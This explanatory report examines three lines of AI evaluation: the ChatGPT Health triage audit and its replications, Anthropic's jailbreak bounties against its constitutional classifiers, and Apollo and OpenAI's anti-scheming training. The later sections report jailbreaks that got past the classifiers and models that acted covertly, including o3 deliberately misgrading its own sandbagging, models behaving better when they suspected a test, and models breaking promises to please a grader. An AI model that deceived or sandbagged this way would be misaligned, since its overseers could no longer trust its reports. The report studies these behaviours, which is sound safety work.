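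Ramaswamy and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argued that their messages were complete and well organised, so if the chatbot failed on these, it was unlikely to do better with the muddled messages that real patients write. But a muddled message may lead the chatbot to ask a question, and the answer may reveal the emergency. The chatbot could do better or worse in real conversations than in the test, and OpenAI is best placed to find out because it has the conversations.

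The risk also affected fewer people than Mount Sinai's announcement implied. Mount Sinai said about 40 million people a day were using the tool, but according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds* (2026), that figure was for health questions to ChatGPT as a whole, and ChatGPT Health still had a waiting list.

### A first replication with new cases

The Macquarie researchers tested the same complaint about format. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) reports two studies. In the first, the researchers gave five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 17 new scenarios, which language models had written under a physician's direction. In one condition, the models got the audit's exam-like instructions and had to pick a letter. In the other, they got a patient's message with no instructions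 and answered freely, and two AI graders turned each answer into a letter. The free answers were right 70.1% of the time, 6.4 percentage points more than the constrained ones.

A follow-up on one asthma case seemed to explain why. The researchers gave each model the same clinical facts 50 times, requiring it to answer with a letter in 25 runs and letting it answer in free text in the other 25. When limited to a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care, GPT-5.2 chose it in 16% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 24%. In free text, all three recommended it every time. The team concluded that requiring a letter could "manufacture apparent failure".

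This striking result had the same weakness as the audit's headline finding. All 25 runs repeat one case, so the tiny p-values show only that the effect on that case was not due to chance. The result also cannot explain the overall 6.4-point difference, because the two Claude models gained most from free answers, between 9 and 18 points depending on the wording, yet were right every time in the asthma test, even when forced to answer with a letter.

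But the same study also contained evidence that the letter format cannot be the whole reason ChatGPT Health did so badly on the symptoms-only asthma patient. The researchers sent GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 variants of the auditors' released messages about this patient, with the letter format intact. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency room in all 16 and Claude Opus 4.6 in 7, while ChatGPT Health had done so in just 1 with the same format.

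The model inside the product may be part of the reason. The audit's log lists it as GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than GPT-5.2. GPT-5-mini, tested through the programmers' interface, would have been a closer substitute for the product than the leading models the Macquarie team used.

### The same 60 cases in four formats

The second study was a more faithful replication. The researchers took the 60 released cases, in the basic variant without an obstacle to care or a dismissive friend, and gave them to six models. They also rewrote each case as an ordinary patient's message with the same facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight of them. Changing the wording and the answer format separately produced four combinations:

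| Wording and answer format | Correct, all 60 cases | Emergencies rated below D |
|---|---|---|
| Released wording, forced letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Released wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, forced letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Free text now did 3.1 points worse than the exact prompt, and the best format was a natural message followed by a demand for a one-letter answer. The last column covers the same four cases behind the audit's 52% figure. The six models failed on these cases a third as often as ChatGPT Health had when given the auditors' exact prompt, but about as often as it had with a patient's wording and free text. Half of the failures with patient wording and free text were on the asthma case that gave only symptoms, which ChatGPT Health had also nearly always missed. Almost a third were on the ketoacidosis case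 that gave only symptoms, which it had never missed.

As Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out, however, their 16.7% should not be compared with the auditors' 52%, because they used one variant of each case and the auditors used 16. On that one variant, ChatGPT Health rated one of the four emergencies (25%) below D. With only one response to each variant, nobody can tell whether the other 15 were harder for ChatGPT Health or whether it did better on the first by chance.

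### Why the result changed direction

The researchers offer three explanations for the reversal. The first study's cases were sparser, and some messages deliberately left out measurements. Its free-text condition also removed the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), so two things changed at once. The third explanation, which they consider the most important, concerns the step that turns a free-text answer into a letter.

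For example, in free-text answers to the symptoms-only ketoacidosis patient, the models typically said that it looked like ketoacidosis. They told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, see someone today, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The graders had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it. One grader counted only 3 of 12 such answers as D, and the other counted 6. When the researchers asked for a letter after the same message, the models chose D in 12 of 12 answers.

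By a rough keyword count, 60% of all free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the model did not know, and 37% asked the patient a question. A single letter can't properly represent such an answer. But the graders also converted free-text answers in the first study, where free text came out ahead, so the conversion alone can't have reversed the result. The differences in cases and system prompts must have mattered too. The team has not put the first 17 scenarios through the second study's four formats, which would separate these effects.

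Requiring the model to answer with a letter may also change the advice itself. When it has to pick one option, it may choose the safer one, whereas in prose it can leave the decision to the patient. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot separate this effect from the effect of scoring. They have withdrawn the general claim that natural conversation "rescues" triage and narrowed the paper's title and conclusions.

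Smaller models that anyone can download show the same inconsistency. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) ran the 60 cases on three of them. With patient-style messages, the smallest, Google's Gemma 3 4B, scored 16.7 points higher when it answered in free text than when it picked a letter. The larger Gemma 3 12B scored 10 points lower in free text, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 6.7 points lower, though the Qwen difference could be chance. In either format, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly whether a case was an emergency from the models' internal activity while reading it. The format apparently affected the models' choice of answer rather than their recognition of the emergency.

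Instructions can also work as a safety control. In an extension of the main replication, the team told models to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how urgently it needs medical attention. GPT-5.3 Instant then got 90% of the 60 cases right, the highest score in the paper. But the team ran each case only once, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 66.7% right with the same instruction.

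### A doctor checks the graders and the answer key

The two AI graders in the second study disagreed on 11.5% of free answers. To check them, a physician on the team blindly reviewed 24 responses, deliberately including many difficult ones. The physician then re-read the 15 contested responses and recorded what each one literally told the patient to do. On all 15, the physician's reading matched at least one grader's, so the graders mostly read the advice correctly.

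The larger disagreement was with the reference answers. The physician's own view of the right level of care fell within the range the auditors accepted for fewer than half of those 15 responses. The physician also rated 20 of 23 responses as safe, including advice to seek same-day care that had counted as a failure.

The physician did not accept that the asthma patient needed the emergency room. Without the symptoms-only asthma case, the audit's headline figure falls from 52% to 38% (18 of 48), and without either asthma case it falls to 16% (5 of 32). This physician was a member of the replication team and disagreed with three doctors who had worked from guidelines. The auditors' argument for emergency care is strong for the version with test results, where low oxygen, weak breathing and raised carbon dioxide suggest that the patient's lungs may soon fail. It is weaker for the symptoms-only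 version, which omits those findings but keeps the same label.

Neither team studied patients, so their results don't show whether advice such as "go to the emergency room if your ketones are high" is as good as a plain D. That depends on what people do with the advice. Someone with ketoacidosis who reads it may own a meter and act at once, or may decide to wait until morning. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose tests in which the model may ask questions and receives scripted answers, which would at least show what it finally advises.

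### What released cases made possible

Ramaswamy and colleagues put their messages, ChatGPT Health's responses and their analysis code online, so outsiders could trace the 52% to four cases, rerun the exact messages on other models, and ask another doctor about the labels. If they had published only the percentage, OpenAI could have called the test unrealistic without anyone being able to check.

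*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026) also used the release, comparing four small open models with ChatGPT Health's released answers. It used one answer for each of 78 cases, including the later suicidal and textbook-emergency ones. ChatGPT Health was not urgent enough in 5.1% of cases, the lowest rate of the five systems. The 52% headline figure comes from the same product and dataset, but the denominator for the 5.1% includes every kind of patient. The paper also reports that 69.2% of ChatGPT Health's explanations contained fabricated details. That figure deserves more suspicion, because the AI grader flagged any clinical detail missing from the patient's message, even a reasonable inference.

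Releasing the cases did not give other researchers access to ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia when the Macquarie team ran its first study. Both studies used the programmers' interface, which does not show the banner, so they neither confirm nor refute the banner results.

Later evidence is indirect. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk respiratory cases. That looks much better than the audit's asthma results, but the study used different cases and did not test ChatGPT Health. The product has also changed. In July 2026, six months after the audit, OpenAI rolled out a dedicated space called Health in ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026).

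Mount Sinai has said it plans to test updated versions. The banner test would be the easiest part to repeat, since anyone with access to the current product could send it the 14 suicidal patients' messages and count how often the banner appears. A retester should add new suicidal patients, because OpenAI can read the released messages and could fix the banner for only those 14. Including patients who are not suicidal would show how often the banner appears by mistake.

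## Paid outsiders try to break Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas has to work against people who are trying to get round it, so paying people to try is a sensible test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done this repeatedly since 2024 for a set of filters it calls constitutional classifiers. No challenger fully succeeded in the first contest, but several have since.

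### Filters trained from written rules

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. Anthropic's researchers start with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the chatbot may and may not help with. For example, the chatbot may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many harmful and harmless requests and answers, and the researchers have these translated and reworded to add variety. They train two classifiers on the results. One reads the user's message, and the other reads Claude's answer as it appears and cuts it off if it starts to look harmful. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an advantage of this method is that Anthropic can cover a new danger by rewriting the rules and retraining.

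A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's challenges were about universal jailbreaks. To defeat the classifiers, a challenger had to find one method that drew detailed answers to every forbidden question on a list. Sharma and colleagues argue that universal jailbreaks matter most because an amateur who wants to make a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong. In their illustration, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is below 1%:

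0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

The argument is weaker when applied to someone who already knows nine of the steps. That person needs only one answer, which would not have counted as a defeat of the classifiers in the challenges.

### No full success in the first bounty

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find flaws in a system. For its first bounty on the classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part over two months. They received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer. An automatic grader passed answers that scored at least half as high for relevant detail as a typical answer from a model with no safeguards.

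None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the best report passed on five. Anthropic cautiously describes the effort as "over 3,000 hours". The researchers' central estimate was 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

One report did seem to describe a complete success, but a software fault had let some text through after the classifier flagged it. The researchers did not count the report because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable if the question is whether the classifier recognises dangerous text, but the system as a whole, which is what users deal with, had failed.

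The larger problem is that this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. A filter that refused everything would have done even better in the bounty. The result shows that strong resistance was possible, but with a refusal rate no company would accept, so Anthropic built a version that refused less.

The figures usually quoted for the first generation of classifiers come from that later version, which was not tested in the bounty. On an automatic test with machine-written jailbreaks, the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computing. This version's rules covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied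 the same improved method to the bounty's broader rules, the resulting classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic.

### Four people pass the public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break a version of the classifiers that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and roughly 3,700 hours of effort. The true number of participants is probably higher, because the announcement's chart shows that 339 people passed the first level, and that count would leave out anyone who tried and failed.

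Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a two-person team, had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one. The other two had also obtained detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic decided that they did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

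Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later described the first generation's record as a bug bounty "in which one universal jailbreak was found". The original bounty found none, so this must refer to the public demonstration, which also offered prizes through HackerOne, the company that runs Anthropic's bounties. The demonstration did produce one universal jailbreak by Anthropic's definition, but Anthropic's later tests of classifiers of this type found more.

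### Results for the successor

In May 2025 Anthropic opened another invitation-only bounty (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). The company offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then moved the participants to Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions that challengers attacked. It classes a finding as high-risk if it gets more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

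| Version | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings that answered all eight | Live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for messages and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The final version starts with a probe, a very simple classifier that reads Claude's internal activity while it answers. The probe takes almost no compute to run and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. Challengers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version.

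Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the final version is the most robust because it had the fewest high-risk findings per attempt. But it also had the fewest attempts. If it were no better than the first version in the table, we would expect this many high-risk findings:

13 × (198,000 ÷ 695,000) ≈ 3.7

There would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. For findings that answered all eight questions, the expected number is 1.1, and the chance of seeing none is about 32%. So the absence of a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic emphasises, would not be surprising even if the filter had not improved. The evidence is even weaker than this because the calculations treat the attempts as independent, although one person may make thousands of them.

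For the last two versions, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize to $35,000, and gave challengers old questions with their marking schemes. This probably made the task easier, which counts in the final version's favour. The researchers also replayed about 7,000 exchanges from earlier challenges and found that a probe and a classifier together stopped more attacks than either alone. That is good evidence for the design, although recorded attacks can't adapt to a new defence.

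### Protection against false alarms

The successor adds much less computing. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% if it guarded Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. The improvement in false alarms is harder to judge. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. The first is the rise in refusals in a small sample of conversations, while the second is the share of all queries that the new filter flagged. Cunningham and colleagues report that their implementation of the older design flagged 0.073% of live traffic. Compared with that figure, the new filter's rate is only about a third lower, and the two versions in between flagged less than the final one.

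The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which a filter runs on real traffic without acting on what it finds. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the new system scored conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded what it would have blocked. This is a good way to estimate false alarms before the filter affects users, because researchers find it hard to invent test questions as varied as the ones people really ask. Some of the flagged queries may have been dangerous, so 0.05% is not strictly a false alarm rate. But dangerous requests are presumably rare, so the share of harmless queries flagged can't be much higher than 0.05%.

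A rate of 0.05% averages about four flags a year for someone who sends 20 queries a day, but flags aren't spread evenly across users. Sharma and colleagues found that the first version's false alarms rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. A chemistry teacher could therefore set off the filter every week, even if most people never do.

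Users don't notice a filter in shadow mode, so they don't react to it. A shadow run can't show whether a chemist whose question is refused would reword it, give up or switch to another company's chatbot, or whether someone with bad intentions would keep trying until something worked. Measuring the effect on users would take a randomised trial with the filter switched on. The flags also don't show what the filter missed, so someone has to check a sample of the conversations it let through.

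Anthropic has since accepted far more false alarms on a more capable model. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to block almost all biology questions, along with many about cybersecurity. The system sends a blocked question to a weaker Claude model. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that at least 95% of early sessions ran without such a switch, so up to 5% may have been affected. (A session can contain many queries, so this is not directly comparable with 0.05%.)

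Two months later, the company rewrote the biology rules to allow more harmless uses. In its own tests, this cut biology-related switches by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The announcement says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it doesn't give the rate of successful attacks before and after the change, so readers can't tell whether protection weakened.

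### What no successes can prove

Zero successes still put a limit on the success rate, under some assumptions. Suppose that each of the 183 people in the first bounty had the same chance, p, of finding a universal jailbreak, and that they worked independently. The chance that all of them would fail is

(1 − p)¹⁸³

This falls to 5% when p is about 1.6%, so we can rule out higher values of p at the usual standard of evidence. Dividing three by the number of testers, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer.

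3 ÷ 183 ≈ 0.016

Even if the assumptions held, this would not be very reassuring. If 500 attackers each had a 1% chance of success, which is well within the limit, the chance that at least one would succeed is over 99%. One success may be enough, since people can share a jailbreak.

The assumptions don't hold, because people differ greatly in skill. If one person in 500 could break the filter almost every time and everyone else always failed, a group of 183 would have about a 69% chance of containing no such expert. The average success rate would be 0.2%, well under the limit, but a government or criminal group would look for the expert.

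Challengers also learn during a test. All four people who passed the seven-day public demonstration did so in its last two days. If each had been equally likely to pass on any day, the chance of that happening would have been less than 1%. Part of the delay was the time it takes to work through eight levels, and Anthropic did not announce cash prizes until the third day. Still, if the demonstration had stopped after five days, nobody would have passed.

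Many people in the first bounty may have stopped before they had a realistic chance of success. By the central estimate, they spent an average of 26 hours each. In the later tests, the four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions against separate filters took an average of 27 hours each, and the one that did so against the combined filter took 100 hours. The times are only a rough guide because the later systems differed from the prototype.

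The zero for the third version in the table is misleading, because the bounty missed universal jailbreaks that existed. Challengers made 569,000 attempts without getting all eight answers. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Anthropic's control over the contests

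Outsiders carried out the attacks, but Anthropic ran almost everything else. It selected the participants for the bounties, wrote the questions and marking schemes, set the prizes, and chose which versions to compare. It compared only its own versions, so the tests can't show whether another company's filter would have done better.

Anthropic's current *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, but Anthropic decides what qualifies at its "sole criteria and discretion". Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal the questions, details of the classifiers or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed, without permission. A participant who thought Anthropic had wrongly rejected a report would therefore need permission to publish the evidence.

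Anthropic has a good reason for the secrecy, since publishing a working jailbreak would help the people the filter is meant to stop. But it could let a government institute or another trusted body regrade a sample of the reports, especially the rejected ones. The public demonstration produced between one and four universal jailbreaks, depending on how strictly one reads its rules for success. Anthropic deserves credit for describing all four, and for publishing the number of complete failures in its later tests.

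Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful participants in the first bounty had mainly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grader, and that many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggested. They may well be right, but the same team built both the filter and the grader, and decided which of them had failed.

The prizes were small for the work involved. The first bounty paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of work, and the demonstration paid about $15 an hour. Most participants presumably earned nothing. Prizes this small may attract enthusiasts, but someone planning a serious attack could spend far more.

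Other conditions favoured the challengers. Anthropic told participants in the first bounty how the system was built and which of their answers had passed. In the demonstration, the grader gave quick feedback, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. A real attacker would have to work out whether an answer was correct, and Anthropic might notice repeated attempts and close the account. In live use, Anthropic also has more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks afterwards, and it watches online forums for signs of them. But it lets some vetted customers use models without the blocking classifiers, and a bounty on the classifiers doesn't test the vetting.

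### What governments and other outsiders have found

Government testers have had more success than bounty hunters. By September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute had found several universal jailbreaks in versions of the classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They found weaknesses before and after release, and one discovery led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. They had much better access than bounty hunters, including unprotected models, internal documents and the classifiers' scores. The results show that the filters had serious weaknesses, but not how hard an attack would be from outside, because a real attacker would not have this access.

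In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks for the classifiers with a fully automated method. This makes the thousands of hours people spent on the bounties a less useful measure of the classifiers' strength, because an automated attack can keep trying without human labor. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) describes the institute's finding that safeguards had improved across the industry but testers could still bypass every system they tried.

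Anthropic again reported that no one had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Its external bounty had lasted more than 1,000 hours, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*, and other outside groups had tried to find one too. Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order.

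The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this a narrow jailbreak and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, the bypass gave an attacker little new, although this too is the company's own assessment.

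The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". That claim would be more convincing if it came from CAISI, with the number of attempts and successes.

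Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had also examined and rejected a researcher's public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to Anthropic, some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and the rest contained only general information that was already public.

The Amazon episode showed that a government may act on a jailbreak that would not have won the top prize in any of these bounties. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with several other companies. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A narrow jailbreak can get a high rating if a single output is dangerous enough.

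## Apollo Research tests OpenAI's training against covert actions

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported on a training method meant to stop models from deceiving the people they work for. In their tests, the training cut deceptive behaviour by about 97%. But the trained models also noticed more often that they were being tested, which may explain some of the improvement.

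### Written rules against deception

Researchers call it "scheming" when an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Nobody can observe a model's goals directly, so the two organisations counted covert actions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. For example, a model might claim to have fixed a program when it hasn't, sabotage useful work, or deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities (sandbagging).

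The researchers never told the models to act covertly, but they built situations in which doing so would help a model achieve a goal. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes one in which OpenAI's o3 had to grade a record of itself sandbagging. The instructions warned that OpenAI would not release o3 if the sandbagging was discovered. Sometimes o3 graded the record honestly only because it had correctly concluded that the situation was a test. In rare cases, it believed a statement that nobody could check its private reasoning, and it deliberately gave the wrong grade.

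In the training method, called deliberative alignment, the model reads a set of written rules and learns to cite and apply them in its reasoning before it acts. The main rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Other rules tell the model to report violations, to treat doubtful actions as forbidden, and to refuse a task and alert someone if it can't follow the rules. If developers only penalise a model when they catch it lying, it may learn to lie more carefully. OpenAI hoped a model that reasons from principles would also apply them in new situations.

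OpenAI did most of the training, Apollo led the evaluations and analysis, and researchers from both co-wrote the paper. Apollo also built training environments, and the two teams shared the training and test data, so Apollo was closer to a co-developer than an auditor. As part of the collaboration, OpenAI gave Apollo limited access to the models' private reasoning, which outsiders normally can't see. Apollo needed this access to measure how often the models mentioned being in a test.

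### A thirtyfold fall

The researchers trained the models only on a narrow set of situations that gave the models a reason to break rules secretly. They tested the models much more broadly, with 26 evaluations and more than 180 environments, including software engineering, office work and strategic games. According to OpenAI, different researchers built the test environments independently.

| Model | Covert actions before training | After | Mentions of being in a test before training | After |
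|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The researchers designed the tests to elicit covert actions, so these rates do not measure how often the models deceive people in ordinary use. Some of the remaining failures were serious. The models sometimes acted covertly without considering the rules, and sometimes did so even after considering them. Very rarely, they invented principles or badly misrepresented the existing ones.

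OpenAI also tested the training on conversations that resemble real ChatGPT traffic, where a model might, for example, claim to have finished a task that it hasn't. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a cut of 55% instead of 97%. OpenAI warns that the two results are not directly comparable because it measured them differently. It also doesn't fully understand why this fall was smaller. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to whether the training would help ChatGPT's users, but it comes from an internal OpenAI test that had no outside check.

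### Did the models behave better because they noticed the test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It is another possible explanation for the results, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. The table counts awareness only when the model mentioned the evaluation in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

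To find out whether awareness of being tested affects o3's behaviour, the researchers edited its chain of thought. Covert actions became more common when they removed reasoning about being in a test, and rarer when they added it. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is good evidence that such awareness makes o3 take fewer covert actions.

The experiment does not show how much of the fall from 13% to 0.4% came from the model's awareness that it was being tested. Suppose researchers could remove all of this awareness from o3, both before and after the training. If covert actions then fell from 14% to 2%, the training would account for nearly all of the improvement. If they fell only from 14% to 10%, most of the improvement would depend on the model noticing the test. In both cases, removing awareness makes covert actions more common, so the experiment's results are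 consistent with either.

The figures in the table do limit what spoken awareness could have done. After training, o3 mentioned a test in 4.5% of samples. Suppose that every one of those samples would otherwise have contained a covert action. The rate would then have been

0.4% + 4.5% = 4.9%

This is still far below 13%. By the same reasoning, o4-mini's rate would have been at most 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before training. If both sets of figures cover the same samples, spoken awareness can explain at most about a third of o3's improvement and two thirds of o4-mini's. The true shares are probably much smaller, since most of those samples would have been honest anyway.

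Silent awareness has no such limit, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic now looks for silent awareness in its models with tools that read their internal activity. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice. But as cheema complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An outsider reading Anthropic's results in 2026 therefore has much the same problem as a reader of the o3 study.

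### Three requirements for a convincing test

When training appears to eliminate a model's covert actions, the model may have become honest or better at hiding them. To tell these apart, Apollo Research argues that training against scheming should meet three requirements: it should work on tasks very unlike those used in training, work whether or not the model realises it is being tested, and overcome any bad goals the model already has.

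The study's strongest result was on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers trained against only one type of covert behaviour, but the improvement carried over to others, such as sabotage and sandbagging. The improvement was smaller on realistic chats, which is a reason for some caution. The study did not meet the requirement about awareness, because in its experiment o3 behaved worse when it no longer had the thought that it was being tested.

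The researchers also tested the anti-scheming training on a model that already had a bad goal. They first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage "GPT-5", its supposed successor, although it never had access to the real GPT-5. This also made the model much more likely to take covert actions unrelated to that goal. The anti-scheming training then suppressed most of the sabotage, but the model still broke the rules to pursue its goal in some further attempts to provoke it.

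This is a useful result, though the test was fairly easy. A goal that researchers have just trained into a model may be easier to remove than one that developed over a long training run. The researchers also did nothing to make the model resist the new training. A model that knew it was in training might pretend to accept the rules to keep its goal.

Later training could also undo anti-scheming training. When the researchers gave the trained o4-mini further training in skills such as coding, its rate of covert actions nearly tripled, from 0.3% to 0.8%, though this reversed only about 6% of the original improvement. The model also treated the rules slightly more as suggestions. A company that continues to train a model would have to keep checking it.

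Apollo's own conclusion was that the method, as studied, is "not sufficient for future models".

### Where the awareness comes from

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the anti-scheming training on a newer model. In the closest follow-up, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) reused the 2025 tests to study models' awareness of being tested. Their post on OpenAI's alignment blog, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, traced o3's awareness to its capability training, the part that improves skills such as coding and reasoning. Over one stretch of this training, before any safety training, the share of samples mentioning an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment tests. It stayed at zero on tests of engineering skill, so the model had not begun to suspect alignment tests everywhere.

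The post also reports how often the model engaged in "metagaming", a broader category that covers reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model, whether or not it thinks it is in a test. OpenAI's ordinary safety training, which came afterwards, had very different effects on different tests. On one that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about its graders or only stopped writing about them. On a sandbagging test, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, so more attention to graders does not always come with better behaviour.

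### Models that aim to please their grader

During training, an automatic grader scores a model's answers. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards. Both aims usually lead to the same answers, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them. In July 2026 Apollo and OpenAI published a method for telling them apart.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their grader. They had a language model write thousands of fictional memos, news articles, interview transcripts and other documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set, then gave both copies the same task.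 The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its work.

The table shows how often models from an early and a late stage of o3's capability training broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
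| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Whether the late model was honest depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted, even though this meant going against OpenAI's leadership. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

The researchers trained the model on documents to keep the grader's preference out of the task itself. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been much simpler, but a capable model may see that as a trap. When they tried it with GPT-5.5, the model in one example recognised the test and wrote its code in the style users preferred.

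Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models with known aims, training three versions of an open OpenAI model to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right aim in most cases, although the version trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They then measured harmless preferences in coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, at four stages of o3's training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training progressed, while its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

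These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the study does not show that the released model breaks promises to please a grader. But it shows how a test of anti-scheming training could mislead, because a model that aims only for a high score would act honestly whenever it thought honesty would score well. The same method could be used on the models with anti-scheming training. If covert actions stayed near 0.4% even when a model believed that its grader rewarded deception, this would be much stronger evidence that the model had learned to follow the rules.

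### The UK institute's replay of a real incident

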